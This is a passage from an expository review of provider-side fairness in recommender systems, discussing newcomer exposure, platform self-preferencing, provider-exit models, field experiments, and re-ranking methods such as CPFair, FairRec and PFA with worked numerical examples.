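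Search is a third possible baseline. Lee and Hosanagar discuss a study of a clothing retailer whose online sales were more evenly spread than its catalogue sales, even though both offered the same products. The retailer did not use collaborative filtering, so something else about shopping online, possibly search, must have spread the sales. But search helps most when customers know what they are looking for. Regular customers can type in the potter's name, but nobody yet knows the name of a workshop that opened last week. A small, established business might therefore do well without recommendations while customers fail to find a new one.

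Recommendations can also influence what people look for later. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations seem to have affected what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. If the same happens in shops, some sales that appear to come from search will have started with a recommendation. Counting only clicks on recommended items would then understate the recommender's effect, whether it helped or hurt a small provider.

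The type of algorithm matters too. In their review of earlier research, Lee and Hosanagar list studies in which recommendations spread sales more widely, including one based on Amazon data. Systems that recommend items with similar descriptions seem more likely to do this than collaborative filtering, since they can recommend products that no one has bought yet. But such systems were rare in online retail at the time. The firm that ran the experiment told Lee and Hosanagar that only two of several hundred companies using recommenders had chosen this type.

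### When the platform has a stake

A platform may also give a provider less exposure because the platform earns more from someone else, which is a different problem from the neglect of newcomers. Suppose a marketplace sells its own newly launched kettle alongside nine others. A recommender that disadvantages new products will place that kettle near the bottom, along with any other new ones. If the marketplace favours its own goods instead, the kettle will appear near the top and may displace a rival that has sold well for years.

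Researchers need to test for neglect of newcomers by comparing new and old kettles of similar quality, and for favouritism by comparing the marketplace's kettle with others that have similar prices, ratings and sales. The two problems also need different remedies, because a rule that promotes all new products could make favouritism worse by giving extra exposure to the marketplace's own new products.

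A shop can favour profitable products without making any of them itself. Suppose 10% of the people who see one lamp will buy it, earning the shop £2 each time, and 8% will buy another, earning it £4. Ranking by expected profit instead of expected sales moves the second lamp above the first, because it earns an average of 32p per viewer instead of 20p. Whether this hurts small suppliers depends on who makes the more profitable lamp. It could be a craftswoman whose lamps sell at a high mark-up, or a large manufacturer that offers the shop a discount for buying in bulk.

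*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* examined the rankings that a retailer's shoppers saw and concluded that the algorithm gave some weight to profit. The paper still estimates that personalisation left consumers substantially better off, and suggests that retailers have a reason to serve shoppers well in order to keep them. Suppliers of less profitable goods don't have the same protection, because shoppers may never notice that those goods are missing.

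Platforms can also sell exposure. *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production* (Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues, 2023), a review for the British government, describes a scheme that Spotify announced in 2020. Companies could have their music promoted if they let Spotify keep a percentage of the money it owed them. If Spotify kept 30% of everything a song earned, for example, the song would need 43% more streams to break even. A large record company can take that risk on 100 songs and make up for the failures with a few successes, but a musician with one song has no others to make up for a failure. The scheme might still be her cheapest way to find listeners.

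The review began with a parliamentary inquiry, which had heard warnings that algorithms could "disempower self-releasing artists". Hesmondhalgh and colleagues found very little sustained public research on how recommenders affect music markets. Work on bias and diversity mostly relied on simulations with limited data, or on data that streaming companies share only with their own researchers. The review lists popularity bias and bias by gender or nationality as the most relevant problems in the literature. Evidence on these biases can't show whether self-releasing artists do worse than equally popular artists backed by a record company.

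### Cafés, museums and other places to visit

Exposure helps a café or a small museum only if people can get there and there is room for them. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual fairness methods ignore both limits. In its extreme example of the first, a fairness rule gives a share t of recommendations to a little-known museum that no user can reach, and the rest to a popular place that everyone can reach. The system's usefulness falls to (1 − t) of its original level. If t is 50%, half of all recommendations are wasted and the museum still has no visitors. Even if users could reach the museum, sending it 500 people a day would not help much if it had room for only 20.

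Their method, SPACE, changes the training data but not the recommender's design. It first groups users by their tastes and by when and where they usually travel. It then sets how many artificial visitors each little-visited place should receive, and from which groups, up to a limit based on a figure such as the most visitors the place has had in a day. Finally, it generates those visitors in the numerical form that the recommender uses to represent real people, and trains the recommender on both. This makes the recommender more likely to suggest the museum to real people who resemble its artificial visitors.

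Zhang and colleagues tested SPACE with five recommenders on three public datasets, each with about 104,000 to 361,000 check-ins (records that a user was at a particular place). They counted the 20% of places with the most check-ins as popular and the rest as the long tail. Fairness scores improved in nearly every test, and accuracy usually stayed about the same or rose. The gains were largest for the recommender GETNext. On the CA dataset, the place a user visited next was among GETNext's top ten recommendations 61% of the time with SPACE and 36% without.

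Some of the improvements are smaller than they look. On a further set of measures, Zhang and colleagues report that SPACE made GETNext 62% fairer. That figure is an average of three percentage changes. The long tail's share of first-place recommendations rose from 3.6% to 10.1%, an increase of 185%. Its share of all top-ten recommendations went only from 6.7% to 6.8%, and the Gini coefficient from 0.924 to 0.908. So the long tail, with four fifths of the places, still had about a fifteenth of the top ten. (For another recommender, MTNet, the paper gives an improvement of 16%, which is the sum of the three changes. Their average is 5%.)

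Zhang and colleagues write that such gains "bolster the economic viability of niche merchants", but they had no data on revenue. Like other tests on stored data, theirs can't show whether more people would have visited. Check-ins are also only a rough measure of trade. A café with 200 customers a day, 5% of whom check in, gets 10 check-ins. Another with 50 customers, 40% of whom check in, gets 20, so it looks twice as popular even though it has a quarter as many customers.

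The long tail in these datasets may also mix new venues with old ones, and independent businesses with branches of chains. To find out how much of the benefit goes to new or small businesses, researchers would have to add each venue's opening date and owner to the data.

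## What happens when newcomers get too little exposure?

When newcomers get too little exposure, nobody finds out which of them are good. Some may give up, and users then lose items they would have liked. In experiments on large platforms, giving new content more exposure led creators to post more, with little or no harm to users. The evidence that providers leave for lack of exposure comes mainly from mathematical models, and the experiments did not measure whether any businesses closed.

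### Who pays for the first try?

Suppose an established potter pleases 70% of her buyers. One new potter in five would please 90%, and the other four would each please 50%, but nobody knows which is which. A buyer who tries a random newcomer has a 58% chance of being pleased, so each buyer is better off staying with the established potter.

Yet buyers as a group would gain if a few of them tried the newcomer. Twenty purchases are almost always enough to tell the two kinds apart, because a good newcomer pleases about 18 of the 20 buyers and a weak one about 10. On average, the trial leaves 2.4 fewer buyers pleased (20 × 12%). If the newcomer turns out to be good, every later buyer's chance of being pleased rises by 20 percentage points. With 1,000 later buyers, the expected gain is 40 more pleased buyers (1,000 × 20% × 20%), and the gain exceeds the loss as long as there are more than 60 later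 buyers. But the first 20 buyers bear the expected loss, while the newcomer and later buyers benefit.

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, studied the same problem in an online job marketplace. An employer who hires an inexperienced worker learns how good that worker is, and a public review shares this information with other employers, who haven't paid for it. Unless workers can compensate the employer for hiring them, employers will hire too few of them. Pallais hired 952 randomly selected workers and gave them either detailed or brief public reviews. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did getting a detailed review. The random selection matters because employers normally choose the applicants who look best, and those applicants might have found more work anyway.

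Some of the later jobs would presumably have gone to other applicants otherwise. Pallais concludes that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market as a whole still exceeded the experiment's cost.

The experiment supports the idea that a first chance can reveal ability a market has overlooked. But Pallais gave people paid work, whereas a recommendation gives a provider only a chance of being noticed. Finding more good newcomers also needn't make success more equal. A worker can do only so many jobs, so employers have to hire others too, but a newly discovered song can reach every listener on a service.

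A platform also has a stronger reason than a single employer to try newcomers, because it serves later users as well as the first ones. It can still lose if disappointed users leave or if a newcomer it discovers moves to another site.

A recommender may lack information even about content that is far from new. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged users to rest. Users randomly chosen to get the boost watched 14.75% more late at night during the campaign week, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

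The system had probably shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and their reactions to the campaign then taught it to show them more. Extra exposure can therefore reveal demand that ordinary use does not. In this case, though, the campaign benefited celebrities rather than newcomers, and the resulting recommendations kept people up later.

### Models of providers who leave

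*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* gives an example with three creators and three groups of users. The platform recommends one creator to each user, and the groups value the creators as follows:

| User group | Number of users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If everyone gets their favourite, Creator 1 has 200/210 of the exposure, Creator 2 has 10/210 and Creator 3 has none. The probability that a creator stays on the platform is

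1 / (1 + exp(−100 × (exposure − 0.10)))

This curve is very steep. A creator with 8% of the exposure has a 12% chance of staying, while one with 12% of the exposure has an 88% chance. Creator 2 gets 4.8% of the exposure, so its chance of staying is about 0.5%. Once it leaves, group 3's best remaining option is Creator 1, and the value each member of the group gets falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

The platform could guarantee every creator a minimum share of exposure. With a minimum of 15%, Creator 2 would almost certainly stay, but the platform would also have to give 15% to Creator 3, whom nobody values much. A better rule sets each creator's minimum in proportion to the total value users place on their content, which is 59 for Creator 2 and 1 for Creator 3. If this rule guarantees 15% of exposure to Creator 2, it guarantees only about 0.25% to Creator 3.

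If the platform redirects the users who lose least, the numbers in the example give these totals:

| | Total value to users |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets their favourite, before anyone leaves | 189 |
| After Creators 2 and 3 leave | 182 |
| Minimum exposure of 15% for every creator | 150 |
| Minimum tied to value, with 15% for Creator 2 | 178 |

The second rule reduces users' total value much less than the first, but the total would still be slightly higher if Creator 2 left. Keeping Creator 2 gives group 3 an extra 7 units of value, while the other users lose about 11 because some of group 2 see a creator they like less. The case for the rule here is that it protects a small group from a large loss. If group 2 valued Creator 2 at 0.7 instead of 0.4, the rule would raise the total to about 184.

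*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which keeping a provider benefits users as a whole. The example has six users and three providers, and a provider leaves unless it gets at least two users a round. Only one user likes the third provider best. If the system matches every user with their favourite, the third provider leaves after the first round, and the reward of the user who preferred it falls from 2 to 0.

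The platform can prevent this by moving two users who barely mind which provider they get. One moves from the first provider to the second and the other from the second to the third, so every provider has two users. If each of these users loses 0.2 in reward, the total reward is 9.8 in every round, compared with 10.2 in the first round and 8.2 afterwards without the moves. Sending the first of these users straight to the third provider would also save that provider, but the user would get no reward and the total would be only 9.1.

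Mladenov and colleagues also ran simulations in which some topics were popular and others had small, loyal audiences. Planning ahead in this way kept an average of 42.0 providers on the platform, compared with 34.4 when users always got the best match. Users were better off on average, although some of those who had been served best were worse off.

Keeping providers was easier when users valued each additional recommendation less than the one before, because a user who has already had several good recommendations loses little if the next one goes to a struggling provider. In one set of simulations, the planned policy kept 34.2 providers when every recommendation counted equally, and 47.2 when each counted a tenth as much as the one before.

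Both models assume that providers leave when they get too little exposure, so they aren't evidence that real providers do. Mladenov and colleagues also assume that the platform knows exactly what users want and that no new providers arrive. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) models creators whose quality is still uncertain. In its model, comparing new creators in a structured way early on, while their reputations can still easily change, made outcomes fairer to them without substantially reducing users' satisfaction.

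### Experiments that give new content more exposure

Many video platforms test new content in stages. *After One-Click Video* (2026) illustrates this with a platform that shows an unknown creator's video to about 100 people, then to about 500 if it does better than similar videos, and so on. A trial with only 100 viewers will often reject a good video. If the average video gets a positive reaction from 10% of viewers, one that appeals to 12% will fail to beat the average about a third of the time.

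Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, used a more flexible method on a platform with billions of users. They reserved one recommendation slot for new and little-seen content. The system shortlisted items for this slot using Thompson sampling, which draws a random click rate for each item from the range that fits its record so far and favours the items with the highest draws.

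Suppose the system starts by assuming that an item's click rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has an average of 10%. An item with no views and an item with 10 clicks from 100 views then have the same estimated click rate. But the system will draw a rate above 20% about 13% of the time for the new item, and well under 1% of the time for the other. The new item therefore gets more chances to be shown because its click rate is more uncertain.

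The experiment lasted a month and, like the one by Su and colleagues, divided both users and content into separate groups. In the group with the reserved slot, 7.2% more items got over 1,000 views a day. Providers also uploaded more, and the increase grew as the experiment continued. Users spent 5.5% more time on content from providers with few subscribers and 0.12% less time on the platform overall, or about four seconds per hour.

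About 50% more videos went on to succeed in Su and colleagues' experiment, which also seems to have encouraged providers. Over time, providers in the group with reserved slots produced more videos that did well, but the researchers left the effects on providers for future work. In a separate test, they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of people who were active and satisfied each day fell, and the loss grew over time.

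That result suggests that users benefit from a larger catalogue, but it probably overstates what they would lose if neglected providers left. Hiding videos at random removes popular videos as well as unpopular ones, whereas if providers with little exposure left, users would mostly lose videos that few people watch.

In *Creator-Side Recommender System*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a system on Kwai, a short-video platform, that picks 200 suitable users for each new video, rather than picking videos for each user. It gives extra weight to people likely to leave likes and comments, because creators can see those but not how long people watched. The system used 2% of all exposure. Over 21 days, the number of creators posting each day gradually rose to 2.9% above the comparison group's, and the researchers report no fall in user satisfaction. The benefit of early exposure may be larger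 than this, since the comparison group's system already gave new videos some help.

Such trials become harder to provide as uploads increase. Kwai's creators upload over 4 million videos a day, so showing each one to 200 people takes about 800 million views. If uploads rose tenfold and the exposure set aside for trials stayed the same, each video would get 20 viewers. *After One-Click Video* argues that staged trials will fail once people can make a video with one click.

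Another approach is to start with people the creator already knows. Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni (2025) tested a system called *SocRipple* on a major video platform. It shows a new video first to the creator's social connections and then to users similar to those who liked it. New videos got 36% more distribution, and users engaged with them at the same rate as before. However, this method probably helps newcomers with few connections less, and they may need it most.

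Pinterest, a site where people save and share images, has changed its whole system to help new content. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes since 2024 have contributed to a 350% increase in views of new content. Some corrected biases in the ranking model, which relied heavily on past engagement and so underestimated new items. During training, the researchers randomly hid parts of items' engagement history, which made the model rely more on the content itself.

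To measure the long-term effect, the researchers limited one group of users to content from before the experiment began. Another group could also see newer content, but the researchers removed an equal amount at random to keep the two selections the same size. New content made results worse in the short term, but better user retention later outweighed this.

Gudmundsson and colleagues report greater diversity among providers, but established brands also post new content and can benefit each time they do. In an early version of the system, an item's chance of selection depended partly on how well its provider's other content had done, so a newcomer's first image would be less likely to be selected than an equally good one from a successful brand.

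### Does low exposure close businesses?

None of these studies follows real firms from low exposure to closure. The experiments measured views, uploads and the number of active creators, which can all change without anyone entering or leaving a market. Suppose 1,000 creators each post every other day, so that 500 are active on an average day. If they start posting slightly more often, the daily number can rise by 2.9%, to about 515, without any new creators joining.

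Leaving a platform is also different from going out of business. A potter may close her Etsy shop and sell more at craft fairs, while a failed company's listings may stay online for months. To show that low exposure causes firms to close, researchers would have to vary exposure at random and follow sellers through business registers or surveys.

We also can't infer much about firms from the effects on video creators. Someone who posts videos as a hobby can stop for a month and start again at almost no cost, whereas a café has to keep paying rent. The café might therefore fail sooner after losing exposure, but its owner also has more reason to advertise or find customers elsewhere.

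### When it is better for a provider to leave

Even if low exposure drives providers out, some departures are useful. If a café closes because people dislike its food, the owner can do something else and a better café can take over the building. Recommending the failing café to keep it open would send more people to bad meals. Pinterest's system similarly ends an item's trial once the data make it seem likely that few users will engage with it.

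A provider with low demand may still be worth keeping. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* points out that Creator 3 might be the only source of a particular viewpoint, or might improve with more support. On the other hand, new providers could replace those who leave, though they help less if the recommender gives them too little exposure as well. The model by Mladenov and colleagues rules out such replacements.

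The argument that it is efficient for providers to leave is strongest when they have had a fair trial. Suppose 100 new potters, 20 of them good, join the shop from the earlier example. If the shop ignores them and they all leave, it loses all 20 good ones. If it gives each newcomer 20 trial buyers and keeps recommending those who please at least 15, it will keep nearly all the good potters and only about two of the 80 weak ones. The trials would leave about 240 fewer buyers pleased, so they make sense only if enough later customers would benefit.

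## Does fairer exposure reduce the harms, and what does it cost?

Re-ranking can spread exposure more evenly among providers, but in tests on stored data it usually makes recommendations less accurate. No study seems to have tested whether it reduces stereotypes, political polarisation or business failures. Many methods balance exposure between popular and unpopular items, which could leave all three harms unchanged or make some of them worse.

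### How CPFair re-ranks a list

Naghiaei and colleagues proposed CPFair in the paper that warned of the three harms. It re-ranks lists that an ordinary recommender has already produced. Shafiloo and colleagues note that re-ranking is attractive to companies because they don't have to retrain the recommender.

Each user begins with a list of candidates that is longer than the list they will see. CPFair gives every candidate a 1 (show it) or a 0 (leave it out), and each user must end up with the same number of items. Within that rule, it tries to maximise

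Total relevance of the items shown − λ₁ × accuracy gap − λ₂ × exposure gap

The accuracy gap is the difference in recommendation accuracy between the most active 5% of users and everyone else. The exposure gap is the difference in exposure between popular and unpopular items. The platform chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which lie between 0 and 1.

Checking every combination of items would take far too long. CPFair can instead adjust each candidate's score and sort the list, because each item fills one place and contributes separately to the total. It adds λ₂ to the scores of unpopular items and subtracts λ₂ from those of popular ones. If an item fits a user's past behaviour, CPFair also adds up to λ₁ for a less active user, or subtracts up to λ₁ for one of the most active.

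Suppose Priya rarely shops online, and the shop has room to show her three of five candidates. The weights are λ₁ = 0.06 and λ₂ = 0.05, and only the teapot fits her past purchases:

| Item | Group | Relevance | With exposure term | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Popular | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Toaster | Popular | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Teapot | Popular | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Handmade mug | Unpopular | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
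| Tea strainer | Unpopular | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Priya sees the kettle, toaster and teapot when items are ranked by relevance alone. The exposure term replaces the teapot with the mug. Adding the accuracy term brings the teapot back and removes the toaster. If Priya were one of the shop's most active customers, the teapot's score would instead fall to 0.69. The method therefore narrows the accuracy gap partly by giving active users worse lists.

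### What CPFair achieved

Naghiaei and colleagues tested CPFair on eight datasets with four base recommenders. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.2832 without any fairness terms. It fell 2.7%, to 0.2756, with the exposure term alone and rose to 0.2868 with both terms. They conclude that a platform can be fairer to both sides without losing accuracy overall.

The detailed results, which cover only two of the datasets, are more mixed. With both terms, accuracy rose in four of the eight combinations of dataset and recommender and fell in the other four. The most active users got less accurate recommendations in all eight. Less active users gained in four, lost in two and saw no change in two.

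These results are also hard to reconcile with the averages. Accuracy on the two datasets was between 0.02 and 0.07, so the other six would have to average about 0.36 to produce an overall figure of 0.28, unless the researchers rescaled the averages.

The figures for fairness to users contain a clearer error. Naghiaei and colleagues write that the exposure term alone worsened the accuracy gap, from 0.3280 to 0.3234, but this is a decrease, and a smaller gap is fairer. In the detailed results the gap did widen on two datasets, from 0.380 to 0.388 on Epinions and from 0.221 to 0.227 on Gowalla, a location-sharing service. Either the two averages were swapped or the gap narrowed enough on the other datasets to outweigh these increases.

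CPFair's effect on exposure depended heavily on the base recommender. On Epinions, it raised unpopular items' share of recommendations from 17.2% to 38.9% with one recommender, but only from 0.9% to 1.5% with another, probably partly because re-ranking can promote only items that are already candidates. The method can also overshoot, because its formula rewards a negative exposure gap. With one recommender on Gowalla, unpopular items received 51.2% of recommendations.

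### A guaranteed minimum

In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) proposed guaranteeing providers a minimum level of exposure rather than equal exposure. They argue that equal exposure could badly damage recommendations and leave providers little reason to improve. They compare their guarantee to a minimum wage, which protects the lowest paid without making incomes equal.

The highest minimum that a platform can offer every provider is

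(number of users × recommendations per user) / number of providers, rounded down

A guaranteed minimum number of recommendations can be fair and still be too small to keep any provider in business. In one dataset from Google's local business listings, 11,172 users each got 20 recommendations from 855 businesses, so each business could be guaranteed at most 261 recommendations. In a Last.fm dataset with 1,892 users and 17,632 artists, each artist could be guaranteed at most two. If one recommendation in ten won a customer, the first guarantee would bring a business about 26 customers, while the second would probably bring an artist none.

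FairRec also limits how unevenly users share the loss in recommendation quality. Suppose Uma's list is worth 2.4 to her, and she would value Ravi's list at 2.9. FairRec allows this if removing one item from Ravi's list would reduce its value to her to 2.4 or less. It is often impossible to ensure that no user prefers another's list, since two people can't both have the only copy of something. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022), an extended version of the work, adds a step that swaps lists between users who would prefer each other's.

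All users are covered by the guarantee to users, but only most providers are guaranteed the full minimum. The minimum also counts all 20 places equally, as if users paid the same attention to each. Under the standard assumption used in the job-site example, an item in twentieth place gets about 23% of the attention of the top one, so a business could receive its 261 recommendations and still get less than a quarter of the attention that 261 top places would bring.

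### Changing the target without retraining

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PFA, which adds a small neural network to a trained recommender. The network learns a correction to each item's score, so a platform can change its fairness target by retraining only this network and leaving the recommender as it is.

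During training, PFA measures how far each group's share of exposure, p, is from its target share, t:

Distance from target = sum over groups of p × log(p / t)

If two groups have 80% and 20% of exposure and the target is 50% each, the distance is 0.19. At 60% and 40% it is 0.02, and it reaches zero when the shares match the target. PFA is also designed to even out exposure within each group and keep recommendations accurate.

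Unlike Naghiaei and colleagues, Li, Cheng and colleagues measured exposure by provider. They counted brands in two Amazon datasets and brewers on RateBeer, a beer review site. The table gives the Gini coefficient of providers' exposure, with the loss of accuracy in brackets:

| Method | Amazon beauty products | Amazon films and TV | RateBeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
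| FairRec | 0.69 (15%) | 0.69 (7%) | Did not finish in time |
| CPFair | 0.64 (7%) | 0.65 (17%) | 0.87 (21%) |
| PFA | 0.63 (6%) | 0.64 (6%) | 0.85 (13%) |

Li, Cheng and colleagues call PFA's loss of accuracy negligible, but that is hard to accept when the loss is 13%. Tests on stored data may overstate what users lose, though. Exposure also remained very unequal on RateBeer.

CPFair did much worse here than in its original tests. The datasets, base recommender and list length all differed, and Li, Cheng and colleagues chose settings mainly for their effect on inequality. A platform therefore can't assume that the original result, greater fairness with no loss of accuracy, will hold on its own data.

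Li, Cheng and colleagues also found that CPFair moved exposure towards less exposed groups of providers but made it less equal within those groups, with a few providers receiving much of the gain. The researchers call this "pseudo-fairness", and a comparison of group totals would not show it.

### Equal exposure, unequal income

Providers may not benefit equally even if they get equal exposure. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) argue in their critical review *Fair ranking* that researchers too often treat a high position as if it were the benefit itself.

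An appendix to *Fair ranking* (2022) gives an example in which two employers each see a list of three workers. The first list has a red worker above two blue ones, and the second has a blue worker above two red ones. If the three places get 60%, 30% and 10% of attention, each group's exposure adds up to 1. But if the second employer is prejudiced and ignores the blue worker, the two red workers in effect move up a place. The red group then gets 1.5 units of actual attention and the blue group 0.4.

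Real employers can weaken the effect of a fair ranking in similar ways. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), a study of online hiring, found that fair rankings generally increased the number of candidates selected from under-represented groups, but the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

The timing of exposure matters too. In another example from the appendix, two news agencies publish equally good articles about the same event. The top place gets 60% of attention and the second 40%, and the agencies swap places after the first round, so their total exposure is equal. If readers' interest halves by the second round, weighting attention by interest gives the first agency 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 units and the other 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

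Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, propose dividing income fairly instead. They calculate it as

Income = exposure × income per unit of exposure at that time

and consider a ranking fair if each item's total income is proportional to its relevance. Suppose two equally good cafés get 100 views each. One appears at lunchtime, when a view brings in £2, and the other in mid-afternoon, when a view brings in 50p. They earn £200 and £50. Giving the first café 40 of its lunchtime views and the second 160 afternoon views would bring each £80, but they would earn £90 less between them. If they split the lunchtime and afternoon views equally, each would earn £125 and nothing would be lost.

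In one test, Li, Yang and colleagues' method cut their measure of income unfairness from 24.2 to 1.2, while accuracy was 12% lower than when ranking by relevance. The incomes were partly artificial, because the researchers took patterns of income over time from real advertising and shopping records and assigned them to unrelated documents from search datasets. All the fair-ranking methods in the test aimed for equal income relative to relevance, so the results don't show how unequal incomes would be if a platform equalised exposure alone. To use this method, a platform would also need to estimate what a view is worth to each provider, and many sales happen where the platform can't track them.

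### Spillovers, copies and delays

Other parts of a site can make exposure unequal even when the ranking is fair. In one example from *Fair ranking*, a shop recommends five items equally often, but each item's page also links to two similar items. If a fifth of visitors follow these links, and most of the links lead to the same two items, those two end up with 24% of exposure each and the least linked item with 16%. Visitors from search engines and social media can create further inequality that the recommender doesn't control.

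Providers may also exploit exposure rules. Suppose two sellers each list two products, and every product gets an equal share of recommendations. If one seller lists a copy of a product under a new name, that seller's share rises from 50% to 60%. Rules that favour unpopular items could encourage a company to spread its sales over many slow-selling listings. A platform can make this harder by setting targets for sellers rather than products, but then a seller may open several accounts.

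The timing of a correction can matter as much as its size, because the feedback loop favours items with an early lead. Patro and colleagues caution that nobody has yet shown in practice that continually rebalancing exposure overcomes this advantage. They recommend simulating a method's long-term effects before using it, and warn that without such tests, static fairness rules could become "fair-washing".

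### Would the three harms shrink?

The usual approach of moving exposure from popular to unpopular items is poorly suited to reducing stereotypes. Women wrote a larger share of Amazon's most popular books than of the books readers chose, so moving exposure away from popular books could reduce women's share. Re-rankers that use authors' or artists' gender can raise it, but the effect on beliefs would probably be modest. The strongest re-ranker in the Last.fm simulations raised women's share of recommendations by about six percentage points. That would shift beliefs by about four points if they responded as strongly as they did to pictures of perukers (wigmakers), an unfamiliar occupation, and by under one point if they responded as weakly as beliefs about familiar occupations did. The effect of playlists may be smaller than either estimate.

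In politics, giving unpopular sources more exposure could do harm. Suppose two large mainstream outlets share 80% of exposure and eight small outlets, four of them fringe, share the rest equally, so the fringe outlets have 10%. Dividing exposure equally between the two groups would raise the fringe outlets' share to 25%, and giving every outlet the same exposure would raise it to 40%. If the small outlets were local newspapers, either rule might improve the news people see.

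Such a rule could also make individual feeds more one-sided. CPFair gives every unpopular item the same bonus, so the unpopular items that reach the top of a user's list are the ones the system already predicted that user would like. Readers would tend to get small outlets that share their politics. A platform could set separate targets for conservative and liberal outlets within every feed, but the Facebook experiment that changed the political mix of feeds found no measurable effect on polarisation.

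Fairer exposure has the best chance of helping new businesses, if the platform gives it to newcomers specifically. On large platforms, minimum exposure and reserved slots for new content have brought good items to light and encouraged creators to post. By contrast, CPFair's tests left out items with few ratings, and Li, Cheng and colleagues leave providers with no exposure history to future work. A rule that favours unpopular items would also help an established company's slow sellers, which may compete with a newcomer for the same places. This evidence does not show that more new firms would survive.

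### Who should choose the target?

Naghiaei and colleagues leave the choice to the system's designers, and FairRec leaves the size of the minimum to the platform. This is practical because the platform has the data to measure a rule's drawbacks. But a platform that sells its own products or earns more from some providers has a conflict of interest. It may also choose whichever measure makes its current system look fair.

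A target that sounds neutral can strongly favour some providers over others. In their tests, Li, Cheng and colleagues divided providers by past exposure into a top 20%, a middle 60% and a bottom 20%, and aimed to give each group a third of recommendations. If a platform achieved this, the average provider in the bottom group would get three times as much exposure as the average provider in the middle group. Some platforms might want that, but providers in the middle group could reasonably ask for a justification.

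Providers, users or governments could decide how to share exposure instead of the platform, but each has weaknesses. Providers know what exposure is worth to them, but established ones are easier to consult than those who have not yet joined or have already left. Users bear much of the burden of fairer exposure and may prefer the original recommendations, as participants in one study of job recommendations did. Governments can act for people outside the platform, but a government that decided how much exposure each news outlet should get could favour those that support it.

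Patro and colleagues want developers, affected communities, outside experts and public agencies to help assess these systems. They also question whether one idea of fairness suits every market. Jobs and housing are essential, so the case for dividing access to them fairly is strong, but a single online sale rarely changes anyone's life. FairRec's designers would reply that many sellers depend on such sales for their living.

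It makes sense for the decision to depend on what is at stake. For jobs and housing, anti-discrimination law should set limits that a platform can't break to make its recommendations more accurate. Shopping and music platforms can reasonably choose their own targets if they publish the rule and its results and let outsiders check them. For political content, a platform should avoid targets based on viewpoint unless there is broad agreement across parties, and should hold every source it promotes to basic standards of factual accuracy.

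Outside checks matter because a platform can define success narrowly. Under European Commission guidelines on trustworthy AI, developers should test that a system works as intended throughout its life. Patro and colleagues point out that a platform could meet this standard by checking each ranking separately, without examining spillovers or long-term effects.

### The case for and against intervening

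One argument for intervening is that leaving the ranking alone is also a choice, because the ordinary system already determines who gets seen. Giving newcomers a limited trial can correct some of its mistakes with little downside. Where equally good providers get very different exposure, fairness is also a reason to intervene, regardless of wider social effects. For example, a qualified applicant whom employers never see has lost an opportunity whether or not anyone's stereotypes change.

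The main argument against fairer exposure is that it is certain to make recommendations worse for users but may not reduce the harms. Worse recommendations waste users' time, and some users may leave, which would hurt providers too. A badly chosen exposure target can reward copied listings or low-quality items, or let a platform claim to be fair while a few providers get most of the gain.

These objections are strongest against permanent rules that give popular and unpopular items equal exposure, because popularity is a poor guide to who deserves help. They are weaker against short trials for newcomers, which end if users aren't interested, and against rules that prevent discrimination in hiring. For reducing polarisation, the evidence is better for showing fewer hostile posts than for giving small outlets more exposure.
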